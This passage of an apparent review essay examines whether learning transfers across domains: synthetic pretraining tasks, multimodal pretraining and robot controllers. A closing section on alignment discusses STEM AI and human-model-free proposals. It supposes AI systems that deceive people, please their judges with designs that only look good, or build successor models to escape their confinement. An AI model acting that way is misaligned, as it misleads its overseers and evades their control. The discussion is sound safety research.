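The two most recent studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how well models answered questions and did not claim that the models predicted text better. Stern and colleagues mainly measured text prediction. A model that got slightly better at finding a fact earlier in a passage might score higher on a reading test while its average prediction performance over all tokens hardly changed. But Stern and colleagues also gave their models 22 question-answering and reasoning tests and found gains only in some of the smallest experiments, so the results do conflict on such tests.

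Model size might explain the conflict, since the models that gained most consistently had more than a billion parameters. Starting weights might also explain it, because Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary them. Extra computing is a less likely explanation, because an additional stage of training on ordinary text produced little improvement in their experiments. But that comparison may have been slightly unfair to text, because the team restarted part of the training procedure between the two stages, and Stern and colleagues found that such a restart harms a model that is just continuing with text. Researchers could settle much of this by training a 3-billion-parameter model with the better starting weights and measuring both text prediction and test scores.

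### What the successful patterns have in common

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested earlier researchers' idea that practice on brackets might teach a model something like grammar. They asked models to choose the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". Practice on brackets dependably improved the models' choices in only one of 12 combinations of model size and text. When the models had to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a passage, they improved in all 12 combinations, and dependably in seven. Grids, which lack the nested structure of grammar, helped the models about as much as brackets did.

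The common element seems to be finding the right earlier item and using it. A closing bracket depends on an earlier opening bracket, and a cell depends on certain cells in the previous grid. Lee and colleagues found that training their models on grids produced 22 times as many attention units that look back to an earlier copy of the current token. This is half of what a model needs to continue a pattern it has seen before. The same operation is useful for remembering a character's name in a novel or a variable in a program.

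Removing duplicates does not fit this pattern as well. It requires a model to know whether a symbol has appeared but not where, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that practising it lowered test scores by 7.2 points. Jiang and colleagues, however, found it among the most useful exercises. The amount of practice may matter, because Yamaguchi and colleagues used around a billion tokens of it and Jiang and colleagues only a few million. An exercise that teaches a model a useful operation might also teach it to ignore everything else if the model practises it too much.

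The skills that transferred between domains in these experiments were therefore operations on sequences, such as looking something up or inferring a rule from examples, and general problem-solving methods, such as looking for an invariant. This contradicts the premise that learning always stays in the domain where it began, and it goes beyond AlphaZero, which learned each new game from scratch. But all the tests were also symbolic. A model trained on brackets may be better at finding the relevant line of a recipe, but the brackets contain no information about how long an onion takes to brown, which the model has to learn from text or another source that describes onions. When Yamaguchi and colleagues followed the bracket training with only code and mathematics, leaving out web text, the average gain fell from 1.9 points to 0.2.

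The mathematics experiments depend on text even more. Qwen and Gemma had already been trained on text about science, planning and conversation before the extra training began, so the mathematics problems did not have to teach them those subjects. The results show that narrow practice can improve or worsen how a broadly trained model uses what it has learned, but not how a model trained only on mathematics would do at planning or conversation. Such a model would not understand the questions, so a fair test would have to let it learn some language first and measure how much the mathematics training sped up that learning.

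## Do images and video make a model better at reasoning in text?

Photographs and videos contain information about the natural world, unlike brackets and grids. If abstract reasoning depends on experience of that world, adding photographs and videos to a language model's training data should improve its reasoning, even on problems stated entirely in words. Several teams tested this in 2026 by training similar models with and without images. They found little effect on general reasoning in text and a modest improvement in reasoning about space.

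### Two ways to add images

Engineers usually build a multimodal model by joining a trained language model to a separately trained vision encoder, which turns an image into a series of lists of numbers. A small connecting layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words, and engineers then train the combined system on images with captions or questions. This method saves compute by reusing trained networks, but it is a poor test of whether images help a model learn to reason, because the language model learned most of its reasoning before it received any images.

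In native multimodal pretraining, engineers instead train one network on text and images from the start. They cut each image into small squares, and a simple layer converts each square into a list of numbers that goes into the same sequence as the words. The network can then use the squares of a photograph to predict the word "dog" in its caption. Text and images share the same weights throughout, so what the network learns from images could affect how it handles text. But to compare versions fairly, researchers have to train each one from scratch, so they use small models.

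### Seventy-five billion extra tokens

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained every model on the same 250 billion tokens of text, plus 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens from captioned images and web documents that mix text and pictures. Their six model sizes ranged from 71 million to 3 billion parameters, counting only those used for each token. The models were trained to predict text but not images.

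Adding multimodal data made little difference to average scores on 16 text tests at any model size. The largest model averaged 44.8% without multimodal data and 46.0% with 75 billion tokens of it. The main exception was a spatial reasoning test with questions about a maze or a map described in words. The largest model's score on this test rose from 36.0% to 41.4%, while the smallest models gained hardly anything. Part of the largest model's gain may be luck, because scores on this test fluctuated during training. The largest text-only model had reached 40.3% after 225 billion tokens, then dropped by more than four points.

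Wu and colleagues also estimated what the multimodal data cost in computing. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of tokens, so adding 75 billion tokens to 250 billion raises it by 30%. To find how much of that a model needs to predict text as well as a text-only model does, the team fitted a curve to the results:

text loss = E + (A / C)^β

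C is the compute spent on text. E and β are the same for every mixture, while A depends on how much multimodal data the mixture contains. A smaller A means the model needs less compute on text to reach the same loss. With 0.3 multimodal tokens per text token, A was 0.899 times its text-only value. To match the loss a text-only model reaches with 1 unit of compute, the model therefore needs 0.899 units for text plus 0.3 × 0.899 = 0.270 units for the multimodal data.

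| Multimodal tokens per text token | Compute on text | Compute on multimodal data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.095 | 1.047 |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 0.183 | 1.098 |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 0.270 | 1.169 |

Matching the text-only model therefore takes about 5%, 10% or 17% more compute. If the multimodal data had not helped the models predict text at all, the figures would have been 10%, 20% and 30%, so the data made up for part of the compute used to train on them. Someone who cares only about predicting text would still do better to use all the compute on text. These figures are estimates from a fitted curve, and a developer might have to change the model's size to achieve them.

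### The same captions with blank pictures

Captions are text too, so the gain could have come from the words in the multimodal data rather than the pictures. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a second study by much the same team, separated the two by training a pair of models at each size. One model received the images, and the other received the same blank token in place of every image square. The captions, data order and settings were the same for both.

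Both versions predicted ordinary text equally well. Their losses differed by at most about 0.13%, and the average difference was almost exactly zero. The models with images predicted captions and other text near images considerably better than the models with blanks, so they were using the images. This advantage grew from about 3% to 8% as compute increased. The savings on text in the earlier study therefore probably came from the words that accompanied the pictures.

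The largest model with images is evidently the same one as in the earlier study, since its scores match. That allows a three-way comparison, in per cent:

| Test | Text only | Captions with blanks | Captions with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 general language tests | 45.4 | 45.8 | 46.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.8 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.7 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
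| BBH (multi-step reasoning) | 45.0 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 48.7 | 52.1 | 54.2 |

The pictures did not improve either mathematics score, and the multi-step reasoning score was four points lower with them. The team trained each model only once, so differences of a few points on one test are weak evidence.

Spatial reasoning improved more. On 15 tests given entirely in words, the largest model averaged 44.3% when trained with images and 39.9% when trained with blanks. That final gap was larger than the average of about 1.9 points across the 13 checkpoints at which the team tested both versions. At three of those checkpoints, the version trained with images scored slightly lower. The most persistent gains were in locating objects, following routes and planning. Images gave no consistent advantage in physical common sense, such as choosing the better of two ways to do a household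 task, although experience of the natural world might seem most useful there.

The planning test uses a world of blocks like SHRDLU's. The model reads a description of blocks on a table and has to list the moves that build a certain tower. The model with images succeeded in 27.6% of attempts, and the model with blanks in 21.0%. For one ten-block tower, the model with images listed all 18 moves correctly, while the other stacked three blocks and stopped. But the model with images also broke the rules more often, typically by trying to pick up a block that had another on top of it. This happened in 882 of its 1,964 attempts, compared with 427 for the model with blanks. Longer plans give a model more chances to make an illegal move, so these figures do not show that the model with images understood the rules less well.

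Model size affected spatial scores far more than pictures did. The largest model's spatial average was about 25 points higher than the smallest model's even with blank images, and pictures added at most four more points. The gain with blank images supports the earlier evidence that text conveys a good deal about space.

### Video, captions and notes

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict both words and images, using 520 billion tokens of text and as many of visual data. LeCun was among the senior researchers, and the paper's introduction compares text to the shadows in Plato's cave. When the visual data was video without captions, the model predicted new web text slightly better than a model trained on text alone, but it did slightly worse on a collection of notes less like its training text.

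Models trained on captioned images predicted text worst. The team suspects the captions are the cause, because their style differs from ordinary web text and the kinds of caption that differed most hurt text prediction most. This seems to conflict with the savings Wu and colleagues found, but their multimodal data also included whole web documents, which are closer to ordinary text, and their models did not have to use any capacity to predict images.

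The effect on text was small, and its direction depended on the design. With one design and a fixed amount of compute, perplexity on web text was 13.3 for the multimodal model and 13.6 for the text-only one. With a more efficient design, the figures were 12.3 and 12.0. Tong and colleagues measured text ability by perplexity rather than reasoning tests, so they could have missed a narrow gain like the one in spatial reasoning.

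Text helped the models with vision more than images and video helped them with text. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data made the models better at generating images. This is partly unsurprising, since the tests describe the desired image in words. The team also trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of other data. The models trained on the mixtures answered new questions about images more accurately, even when the other data was plain text. The wording of the tests doesn't explain this result as easily. Plain text also helped models predict what a moving robot's camera would see next, although video helped more. If intelligence had to be built in the natural world first, one would expect images and video to help with text more than text helped with vision.

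### Losing mathematics while learning to see

The conventional method of joining a vision encoder to a language model can seriously damage the model's reasoning. Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, attached a vision encoder to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and fine-tuned the combined model on examples that each contained an image. Its score fell from 73.4% to 49.9% on school mathematics, from 45.6% to 28.0% on competition mathematics, and from 38.9% to 23.9% on multi-step reasoning. Its general knowledge and common sense hardly changed.

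This is weak evidence that pictures themselves harm reasoning. The fine-tuning contained no text-only examples, which developers often mix in to prevent such losses. Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics alone, without pictures, had also made Qwen and Gemma worse at other tasks. A fair test would need a third copy of the model, fine-tuned on a similar number of text-only questions of the same kind.

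Hwang and colleagues also tried training the joined model on 7 million clips of uncaptioned web video before fine-tuning it. The model learned to predict the encoder's abstract description of the next piece of each clip, rather than its pixels, much as in LeCun's JEPA. After the same fine-tuning, this model had lost less of its reasoning ability than the one that skipped the video training. It scored 54.8% on school mathematics, 29.2% on competition mathematics and 29.4% on multi-step reasoning. Video may have accustomed the language model to visual input, so that fine-tuning had to change it less.

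However, on multi-step reasoning, two fine-tuning runs from the same starting point differed by 11.7 points, about twice the apparent benefit of video. The clips also contained only one frame every five seconds, and the team did not try showing the frames in random order. The improvement, if real, may therefore have come from seeing many pictures rather than from learning how things move.

### Better answers about pictures from training on text

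Transfer from text to images also occurs in much larger models. *Magistral* (2025) describes a reasoning model that the French company Mistral built from a model that could already accept images. Mistral applied reinforcement learning using only text, with about 38,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 programming problems, but the model's scores on several visual tests still rose. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, its score rose 5 points to 70%. It gained 4.4 points, to 57.9%, on a harder version, and 12 points, to 52.1%, on a variant in which the question itself is part of the picture.

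The gains were largest on science questions that require a lot of reasoning in words, so the model may have become better at reasoning about images without seeing them more accurately. For example, if a physics question shows a pulley with two weights, reading the weights off the picture is easy, and most of the solution is ordinary mechanics.

*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these possibilities using 926 geometry problems, each with a diagram, an equivalent description in words, and simple questions about what the diagram shows. A model's perception has failed if it cannot say which angle measures 65°, and its reasoning has failed if it cannot solve the problem from the description. Sometimes a model passes both checks but still gets the original problem wrong because it fails to combine the two abilities.

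Most of the models compared had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on text mainly improved their performance on the problems given in words. It seemed to help a little with perception too, perhaps because the models had learned to check their work and looked at the diagram again. Magistral is a different model and learned by reinforcement learning, so these results don't settle where its gain came from, but they make better reasoning the more likely explanation. If that explanation is right, training on text should help much less with questions where the hard part is seeing the picture correctly.

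### Spiegel's objection

These findings are consistent with Spiegel's prediction in The Gradient that combining text, images and actions would not produce a general intelligence. He argues that the relations between the three are too varied for engineers to join them afterwards. People might caption the same photograph "a dog" or "my neighbour's terrier", and a robot could follow one instruction with many different movements. Even if a model represents a photograph and its caption in the same format, separate components turn that representation into words or pictures and supply many of the details. Spiegel concludes that a concept can then mean different things in text and in images.

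He suggests two alternatives. Engineers could let a model read words by looking at them, as people do, instead of treating writing as a separate kind of input. Or they could train an agent through interaction, with one system for perceiving text, images and video, and another for producing text, handling objects and moving around. Specialised processing for images or words would then develop only where it was useful.

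Native pretraining partly answers this objection. In one of their designs, Tong and colleagues divided parts of the network into 256 small components, and training determined which components processed each token. Most came to specialise in text and some in images, while components that handled both were more common in later layers. The same components were active when the model interpreted an image and when it generated one. This is close to the specialisation that Spiegel hoped would emerge by itself, but the model still received text as tokens and did not interact with anything.

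That last difference limits what any of these experiments can show about the embodiment claim, because every model learned from recordings that people had made. The kitten that only watched in Held and Hein's carousel did not develop normal vision. Someone who takes that result as a guide would expect recordings to have little effect. On that view, the weak results are evidence against learning by watching, but they don't show what acting would achieve.

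The experiments provide better, though still partial, evidence about the training claim. They measure what pictures add to hundreds of billions of words, nearly all written by people who could see and move around. A model may gain little from photographs of dogs because it has already read so much about them. That would explain why general reasoning did not improve, but the reasoning would still depend on the natural world through the people who wrote the text. The results make it hard to argue that a model must receive images directly before it can learn to reason in text. The small gains in spatial reasoning suggest that pictures contain some useful structure that the text did not supply.

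Model size is another reason for caution. The largest models in the native experiments used about 3 billion parameters per token, and the best of them solved only about half of a set of school mathematics problems. Images might matter more, or less, to a model capable of research mathematics. Tong and colleagues estimated that as models grow, the ideal amount of visual data rises faster than that of text. For their standard design, they estimated that the ratio of visual data to text should be 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at 1 billion. If they are right, a training mix with enough visual data for a small model would have too little for a large one.

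Researchers could test the value of acting by copying the carousel experiment. One model would control a simulated robot, and a second would receive the same images and a record of the same movements without choosing any of them. Both would also read the same text. If the first model then did better on problems stated only in words, it would have learned something about abstract reasoning from interaction that the second could not learn from the recording.

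## Does what is learned from text and images carry over to robots?

If knowledge from text and images carries over to physical action, a robot controller that starts with that knowledge should do better than one that doesn't, given the same practice. Companies are relying heavily on this. Every industry robot model from 2025 onwards in He and Xu's survey began as a model pretrained on web data.

### From a camera image to a movement

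A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces commands for a robot's motors. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) excludes systems in which a language model only chooses among ready-made skills. The language model in those systems doesn't supply the skills itself, just as an AI directing experienced chefs doesn't supply their ability to cook.

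Earlier controllers had also used models pretrained on web data, but the design of Google DeepMind's RT-2 became the standard, according to Kawaharazuka and colleagues. The model writes movements as if they were text (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023, *RT-2*). At each step it produces eight whole numbers. One indicates whether the task is finished, three give the distance to move the hand in each direction, three give its rotation, and one sets the gripper. All but the first run from 0 to 255. If the forward range were −10 to +10 cm (an invented figure), one unit would be about 0.08 cm, so 128 would mean almost no movement and 91 would mean about 2.9 cm backwards. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the model writes the next eight numbers.

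Many newer models produce smooth movements without turning them into tokens. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogACT2*, describe one with 2.4 billion parameters. It receives the current view from a main camera and two wrist cameras, plus the main camera's view from one second earlier. A pretrained vision-language model processes these pictures and the instruction, and a second network plans the next 30 hand positions. In training, the second network sees true movements mixed with random noise:

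noisy movement = (1 − τ) × true movement + τ × noise

The network learns to recover the true movement. If the hand should move 4 cm, the noise is −2 and τ is 0.5, the network receives 1 and should output 4. Many movements could produce a 1, so the network has to use the pictures and the instruction. To control a robot, it starts from pure noise (τ = 1) and refines it into a movement in several steps.

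Training such a model requires recordings that combine pictures, instructions and movements. The web has plenty of pictures and words but hardly any motor commands, so people usually make the recordings by steering a robot through the task in real time. For RT-1, the predecessor of RT-2, DeepMind used 13 robots for 17 months to collect about 130,000 episodes, or roughly 20 per robot per day. Liang and colleagues assembled 2.5 million episodes from public collections, about 60% of them simulated. These total 9,844 hours, less than the 16,000 hours that LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. Robots also differ in their joints, grippers and cameras, so recordings from one may not work for another.

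### Moving an apple to the number 3

To make RT-2, DeepMind took vision-language models with up to 55 billion parameters and trained them on RT-1's recordings, mixed with the original web data. In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 and RT-1 did about equally well on familiar tasks, but RT-2 succeeded about twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or surroundings.

The difference was larger for instructions that required knowledge absent from the robot recordings. RT-2 could move an apple to the number 3, push a can onto a picture of a heart, or take a drink to the person wearing glasses. The best version succeeded at such tasks more than three times as often as RT-1. Another version, which wrote a short plan before moving, chose a rock as an improvised hammer.

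RT-2 did not learn new movements from text and images. It could put an apple somewhere new, but only by using the kinds of picking, pushing and placing in its robot training recordings. Brohan and colleagues think this is because those recordings contained too few different skills.

RT-2 was up to 1,500 times as large as RT-1, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of web data from the effect of size. DeepMind also trained a 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2 from random weights, and it did very poorly. In that comparison size was a handicap, because a network that large has little chance of learning to see from 130,000 episodes in one office kitchen. RT-1, with 35 million parameters, did well on the familiar tasks, so web knowledge seems to have mattered mainly when something was new.

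### The same network with and without a head start

Two teams made more systematic comparisons in 2026, both in simulation. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, trained the same network on the same robot recordings, once from its pretrained weights and once from random ones. LIBERO-10 consists of ten long tabletop tasks, SimplerBridge of stacking cubes and picking up a carrot, an aubergine and a spoon, and RoboCasa of 24 household tasks for a two-armed humanoid. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

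| Study | Model | Test | Pretrained | From random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | LIBERO-10 | 92.4 | 66.6 |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | SimplerBridge | 45.8 | 19.4 |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | RoboCasa | 49.5 | 20.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SimplerBridge | 46.8 | 18.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PaliGemma-1 | SimplerBridge | 55.3 | 14.5 |

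Lin and colleagues repeated their tests with a second way of generating movements. Across both designs, starting from random weights lowered scores by between 21.6 and 29.2 percentage points. These large networks again had to learn everything from fairly few recordings, so the figures probably overstate how much web data helps compared with the best controller someone could build without it. He and Xu cite an earlier study in which carefully tuned controllers trained from scratch matched or beat those with fixed, pretrained vision on most tests.

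The results also depend heavily on the rest of the training. Both teams tested Qwen3-VL-4B on LIBERO-10, and it scored 92.4% in Lin and colleagues' study and 44.4% in the other. Even when Lin and colleagues trained the model from random weights, it scored 66.6%, higher than all nine pretrained models in the other study. Pretraining helped within each team's own setup, which is good evidence of transfer, but how engineers connect and train the controller can matter more.

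### Good at questions, poor at picking things up

Zhang and colleagues compared nine models and found that those better at answering questions about pictures were also better at controlling a robot on one test, but not on two others. The correlation was strong (0.84) on Calvin, in which the robot attempts five tasks in a row. On SimplerBridge and LIBERO-10 the correlations were −0.36 and −0.19, which with only nine models are indistinguishable from zero. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerBridge. All seven models given extra training on skills that seem useful to a robot, such as pointing to a location in a picture, scored slightly lower on Calvin than the originals.

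The vision encoder most needed retraining. When the team kept it fixed during robot training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on SimplerBridge fell from 46.8% to 25.5%, and PaliGemma-1's fell from 55.3% to 13.3%. Keeping the word embeddings fixed, the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens, made little difference. The team concludes that vision, not language, is the bottleneck, but the word embeddings are only a small part of what handles language, and the team did not freeze the rest.

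Simulated pictures look different from photographs, which might explain why the encoder had to change. To check, the team trained Qwen3-VL-4B further to predict a real robot's movements from real photographs, then built controllers with the encoder fixed. Success on SimplerBridge was 45.7% when the encoder could change during the extra training, 28.0% when it could not, and 27.6% with no extra training. So the original encoder lacked something that control requires, even for real scenes. Control depends on details that a caption can omit, such as where on a spoon's handle a gripper should close.

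### Choosing pictures that resemble a robot's view

Du, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMidtrain*, added a stage of training between web pretraining and robot training. They trained a classifier to distinguish robot recordings from ordinary image-and-text examples, then used it to score the ordinary ones. Ideally, the score is

score = robot density / (robot density + ordinary density)

where density means how common examples with similar features are in each collection. If they are three times as common among the robot recordings, the score is 0.75. The team kept the examples with the highest scores. A question about where objects were in a scene scored high, and one about the text on a book cover scored low.

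With this extra stage, a controller built from the small model InternVL3.5-1B improved from 36.5% to 56.3% on SimplerBridge and from 39.0% to 54.2% on LIBERO-10. Examples picked at random from the same pool raised the scores to 43.8% and 48.4%, so careful selection accounted for only part of the gain. On a real robot arm, success over five tasks rose from 27 of 50 attempts (54%) to 36 of 50 (72%), a difference that could still be luck.

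The results for the second model are less convincing. Qwen3-VL-2B's score on SimplerBridge rose from 38.5% to 45.8% with the extra stage, but Zhang and colleagues, whose training framework the team had adopted, got 49.0% from the same model without it. The gap was larger on LIBERO-10, with 40.2% with the extra stage and 55.8% without it. The extra stage may have partly made up for weaker robot training afterwards.

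### Forgetting how to describe the scene

Training a model on movements can damage the knowledge it was chosen for. He and Xu give the example of a model that could no longer describe the scene it was handling after such training. Similarly, language models' conversation scores fell sharply when developers fine-tuned them on mathematics alone.

Extra practice before robot training seems less likely to hurt a model's later performance when it changes the weights less. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B extra practice in locating objects. With LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, the model's score on LIBERO-10 after robot training rose from 92.4% to 95.6%. When the same practice could change every weight, the score fell to 90.5%. LoRA also did better when the extra practice consisted of recordings from another robot, raising the RoboCasa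 score from 49.5% to 54.0%, compared with 52.0% when every weight could change. Du and colleagues changed every weight and still saw gains, perhaps because their examples were more varied.

Another remedy is to stop errors in predicted movements from changing the vision-language model, while continuing to train that model on questions about pictures. This made training faster and improved performance in new situations, which He and Xu consider the clearest controlled result on the problem. However, they found no study that restored everything lost without a larger training budget.

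### Thirteen thousand years of practice

Robots can also learn in simulators. A physics simulator is a constructed domain, and in one respect it is more like Othello than a real kitchen, because a list of numbers describes its state completely and a program determines what happens next. Practice in a simulator is inexpensive and damages nothing. But every simulator is slightly wrong, and a controller trained in one may come to depend on its errors.

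Domain randomisation deals with this by varying the simulator. Suppose engineers think the friction between a finger and a block is about 0.5, but it is really 0.7. A controller that has only practised at 0.5 may drop the block. If each practice run instead uses a random value between 0.3 and 1.0, the controller must cope with the whole range, which includes the real value. In terms of the Ben-David bound, engineers broaden the source until it covers the target. A controller with memory can also learn to estimate the friction from its first few movements.

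Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used this method to train a five-fingered hand at OpenAI, with about 13,000 years of simulated practice. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the network only had to learn to move the fingers. Training began in a single simulated environment, and a program widened the random ranges as the controller improved. The team measured the benefit on an easier task, rotating a block into one requested position after another, up to 50 times without dropping it:

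| How the team set the random ranges | Average successes in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, with the same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, in the longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Each real average comes from only ten trials, but the first two rows show that a simulation score can be a poor guide to real-world performance. A vision network trained on simulated pictures without random variation also did much worse in reality, misjudging the cube's orientation by 129°, compared with 4° in simulation. With variation, the errors were 7.8° in reality and 6.5° in simulation.

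The hand never practised on a real cube during training, but the team did use physical data to build the simulator. They recorded how the real hand's joints moved and adjusted the simulated tendons to match. The results were also sensitive to the equipment. An older controller that had averaged 18.8 successes on the block task averaged 4.0 after the team changed the hardware and the simulation.

Walking has transferred especially well from simulation to real robots. Brooks's team designed the behaviours of the six-legged Genghis by hand, but engineers can now train thousands of simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in parallel. According to He and Xu, ANYmal learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and the controllers then worked on the real robot. Randomisation alone had failed on an earlier four-legged robot, which also needed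 a more accurate simulation of its motors. In 2023 a drone trained mostly in simulation beat human world champions at racing, after its developers had used real flights to correct the simulator.

These successes contradict the premise that learning never carries over outside the domain where it happened. They are weaker evidence against the training claim, because the simulators contain information about the natural world. Their builders put in the laws of motion and often measurements of the actual robot, much as writers put their experience into text.

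### How well has anyone checked?

He and Xu graded one claim about transfer from each of 185 papers. In 145 of them (78.4%), the comparison changed only the supposed source of the robot's improvement and kept the budget and test the same. Only 15 (8.1%) also reported how much the results varied between runs or trials. Of the 45 claims about transfer from web data to robots, 30 had such a comparison, and 4 of those also reported the variation.

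They found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims as of July 2026. They counted a replication only if a group with no author in common repeated the same comparison under closely similar conditions, so a similar success on a different robot did not count. They chose the papers for relevance and one person did most of the grading, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Still, the conflicting scores for the two Qwen models show how much results could change when another laboratory runs a test.

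### Robots in homes they have not seen

The company Physical Intelligence has some of the best-documented robots. Its model π0.5 cleaned for several minutes at a time in homes that were not in its training data. It was the only one of the recent industry systems in He and Xu's survey with a peer-reviewed paper by July 2026. A later version, π*0.6, also learned from its own attempts and from human corrections. The company reports that this roughly doubled the amount of work it completed and halved its failures on the hardest tasks. The company also claims that π0.7, released in 2026, can control a new kind of robot without practising on it. Several prominent humanoid robots have only a model card, a short description by the developer, so outsiders have little basis for judging them.

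Success rates from different developers are hard to compare because the tasks and robots differ. The survey's most encouraging figure for new surroundings comes from a 2025 study in which four people spent an afternoon collecting demonstrations in many places. The resulting controllers succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments. Adding new places and objects helped much more than repeating demonstrations in the same place. Variety also helped CogACT2 in simulated tests. It succeeded in randomly altered scenes 74.0% of the time after fine-tuning only on tidy scenes, and 95.3% of the time after fine-tuning on both kinds.

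A 90% success rate can still mean frequent mistakes in housework. If a chore has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time independently, the robot finishes the chore without a mistake only about 35% of the time. It can retry some failed steps, such as picking up a sock, but it can't retry after dropping a plate.

### Force, contact and timing

According to He and Xu, web data helps robots most with recognising objects, understanding instructions and dividing a task into steps. It helps least with motion, contact and fine motor control. A photograph of a hand holding an egg does not record how hard the fingers press. Liang and colleagues improved their controller by calculating target movements from the geometry of still pictures, but they warn that this method cannot replace recordings of real contact.

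Simulators do not fully supply what is missing, because contact changes very quickly and depends on tiny details of a surface. Cloth is even harder to simulate. In a 2018 experiment, a robot trained in a randomised simulator succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest cloth task, but only 40% at folding a cloth diagonally and 47% at hanging one up. The robot could find the cloth and make roughly the right movement, but the cloth did not behave as it had in simulation. He and Xu expect randomisation to work less well for touch than for vision, but nobody has run a controlled comparison.

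A robot's timing depends partly on computing speed. The largest RT-2 model produced one to three commands a second. A glass that slides off a 90 cm counter reaches the floor in 0.43 seconds, so the robot could respond at most twice before it landed. Physical Intelligence's π0 can produce up to 50 commands a second, which gives it time to react, but it still has to learn how to react well.

Data from other sources can greatly reduce the amount of physical data a robot needs. In one grasping experiment, a robot trained in simulation succeeded 70% of the time with no real practice. After 5,000 real grasps it succeeded 91% of the time, about as often as a system trained on 580,000 real grasps. A general-purpose robot may therefore be able to learn most of what it needs from other sources and still need some practice with real objects. This supports a modest version of the training claim, that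 physical skill requires some data from the natural world, but these data need not come first or make up most of the training.

The embodiment claim gets less support, because most robot recordings show a person steering the robot. The controller learns by imitating those movements, much as a language model learns by imitating writers, and doesn't need to try anything itself. π*0.6 improved after training that included its own attempts, which suggests that acting helps. But that stage of training also included human corrections and demonstrations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the robot's own experience.

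## Would confining an AI to one domain keep it safe?

Robot developers want learning to carry over between domains, but people might prefer that it didn't in some systems. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, worry about systems that are far more capable than people and pursue the wrong goals. If learning doesn't carry over, a system trained only on mathematics could surpass every mathematician and still be unable to carry out a plan among people, whatever its goals. Confining training to one domain gives less protection than it seems to if learning does carry over.

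### A scientist that knows nothing about people

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a proposal called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings to check that it was not thinking about anything else. The model would mainly lack knowledge of people, which would make tricking them much harder. Hubinger thinks such a model could still bring huge benefits, for example by working out how proteins fold or by developing nanotechnology.

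Hubinger does not consider the training objective itself safe. The best possible solver of technical problems would probably have goals that conflict with people's, since more resources help with almost any problem. Confining a model to its subject is meant to keep it from ever developing such goals. But even a model that thinks only about its subject could design a second model that thinks about other things, so developers would need further restrictions, such as making sure the model cares only about its current task.

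The proposal also limits the model's uses. STEM AI could not help researchers align later systems, because its safety comes from not thinking about people. Its inventions might make advanced AI easier to build without making it safer. Hubinger suggests that STEM AI could work on simulating human brains instead, but is unsure how much that would help. That work would also fit poorly with keeping the model from thinking about people, since a simulated brain is an extremely detailed model of a person.

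### Designs that look good and designs that are good

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) ask for more research on AI systems that contain no models of people, not even those that safety researchers build in deliberately, such as a model of what people approve of.

The main example is a system that designs public transport for a new city. People judge its designs for imaginary cities before trusting it with the real one. A system that has learned what people approve of may produce designs that only look good. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose half of a system's designs are good and the judges approve 90% of the good ones. If the system hasn't learned what the judges like, they might also approve 10% of its bad designs, and an approved design is good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If it has learned to please them and they approve 60% of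 its bad designs, the probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6.

Models of humans also make programming errors more dangerous. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective in a puzzle-solving system, the system avoids solving puzzles. The same mistake in a system with a detailed model of human wishes could make it pursue whatever people least want.

Kumar and Garrabrant see several difficulties with their own suggestion. A system without human models could prove theorems or perhaps control very precise manufacturing, but it is unclear how anyone would use those abilities to bring about a better future. Many useful tasks, such as designing public transport, are about people. Even abstract puzzles reveal a little about whoever made them. A system that people watch and correct is also likely to learn about them from the corrections.

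### One bit per theorem

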